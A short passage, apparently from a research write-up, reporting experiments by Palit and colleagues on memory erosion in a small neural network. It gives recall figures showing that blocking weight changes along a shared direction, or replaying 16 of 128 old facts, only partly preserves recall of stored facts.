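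Protecting access to stored facts also has limited value if the storage itself continues to erode. In the small network, Palit and colleagues blocked every weight change along the shared direction during training. Recall of old facts no longer collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45 per cent, lower than the 51 per cent without the block. Replay had a similar limit. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 during training from 17 to 50 per cent, but it raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 per cent.
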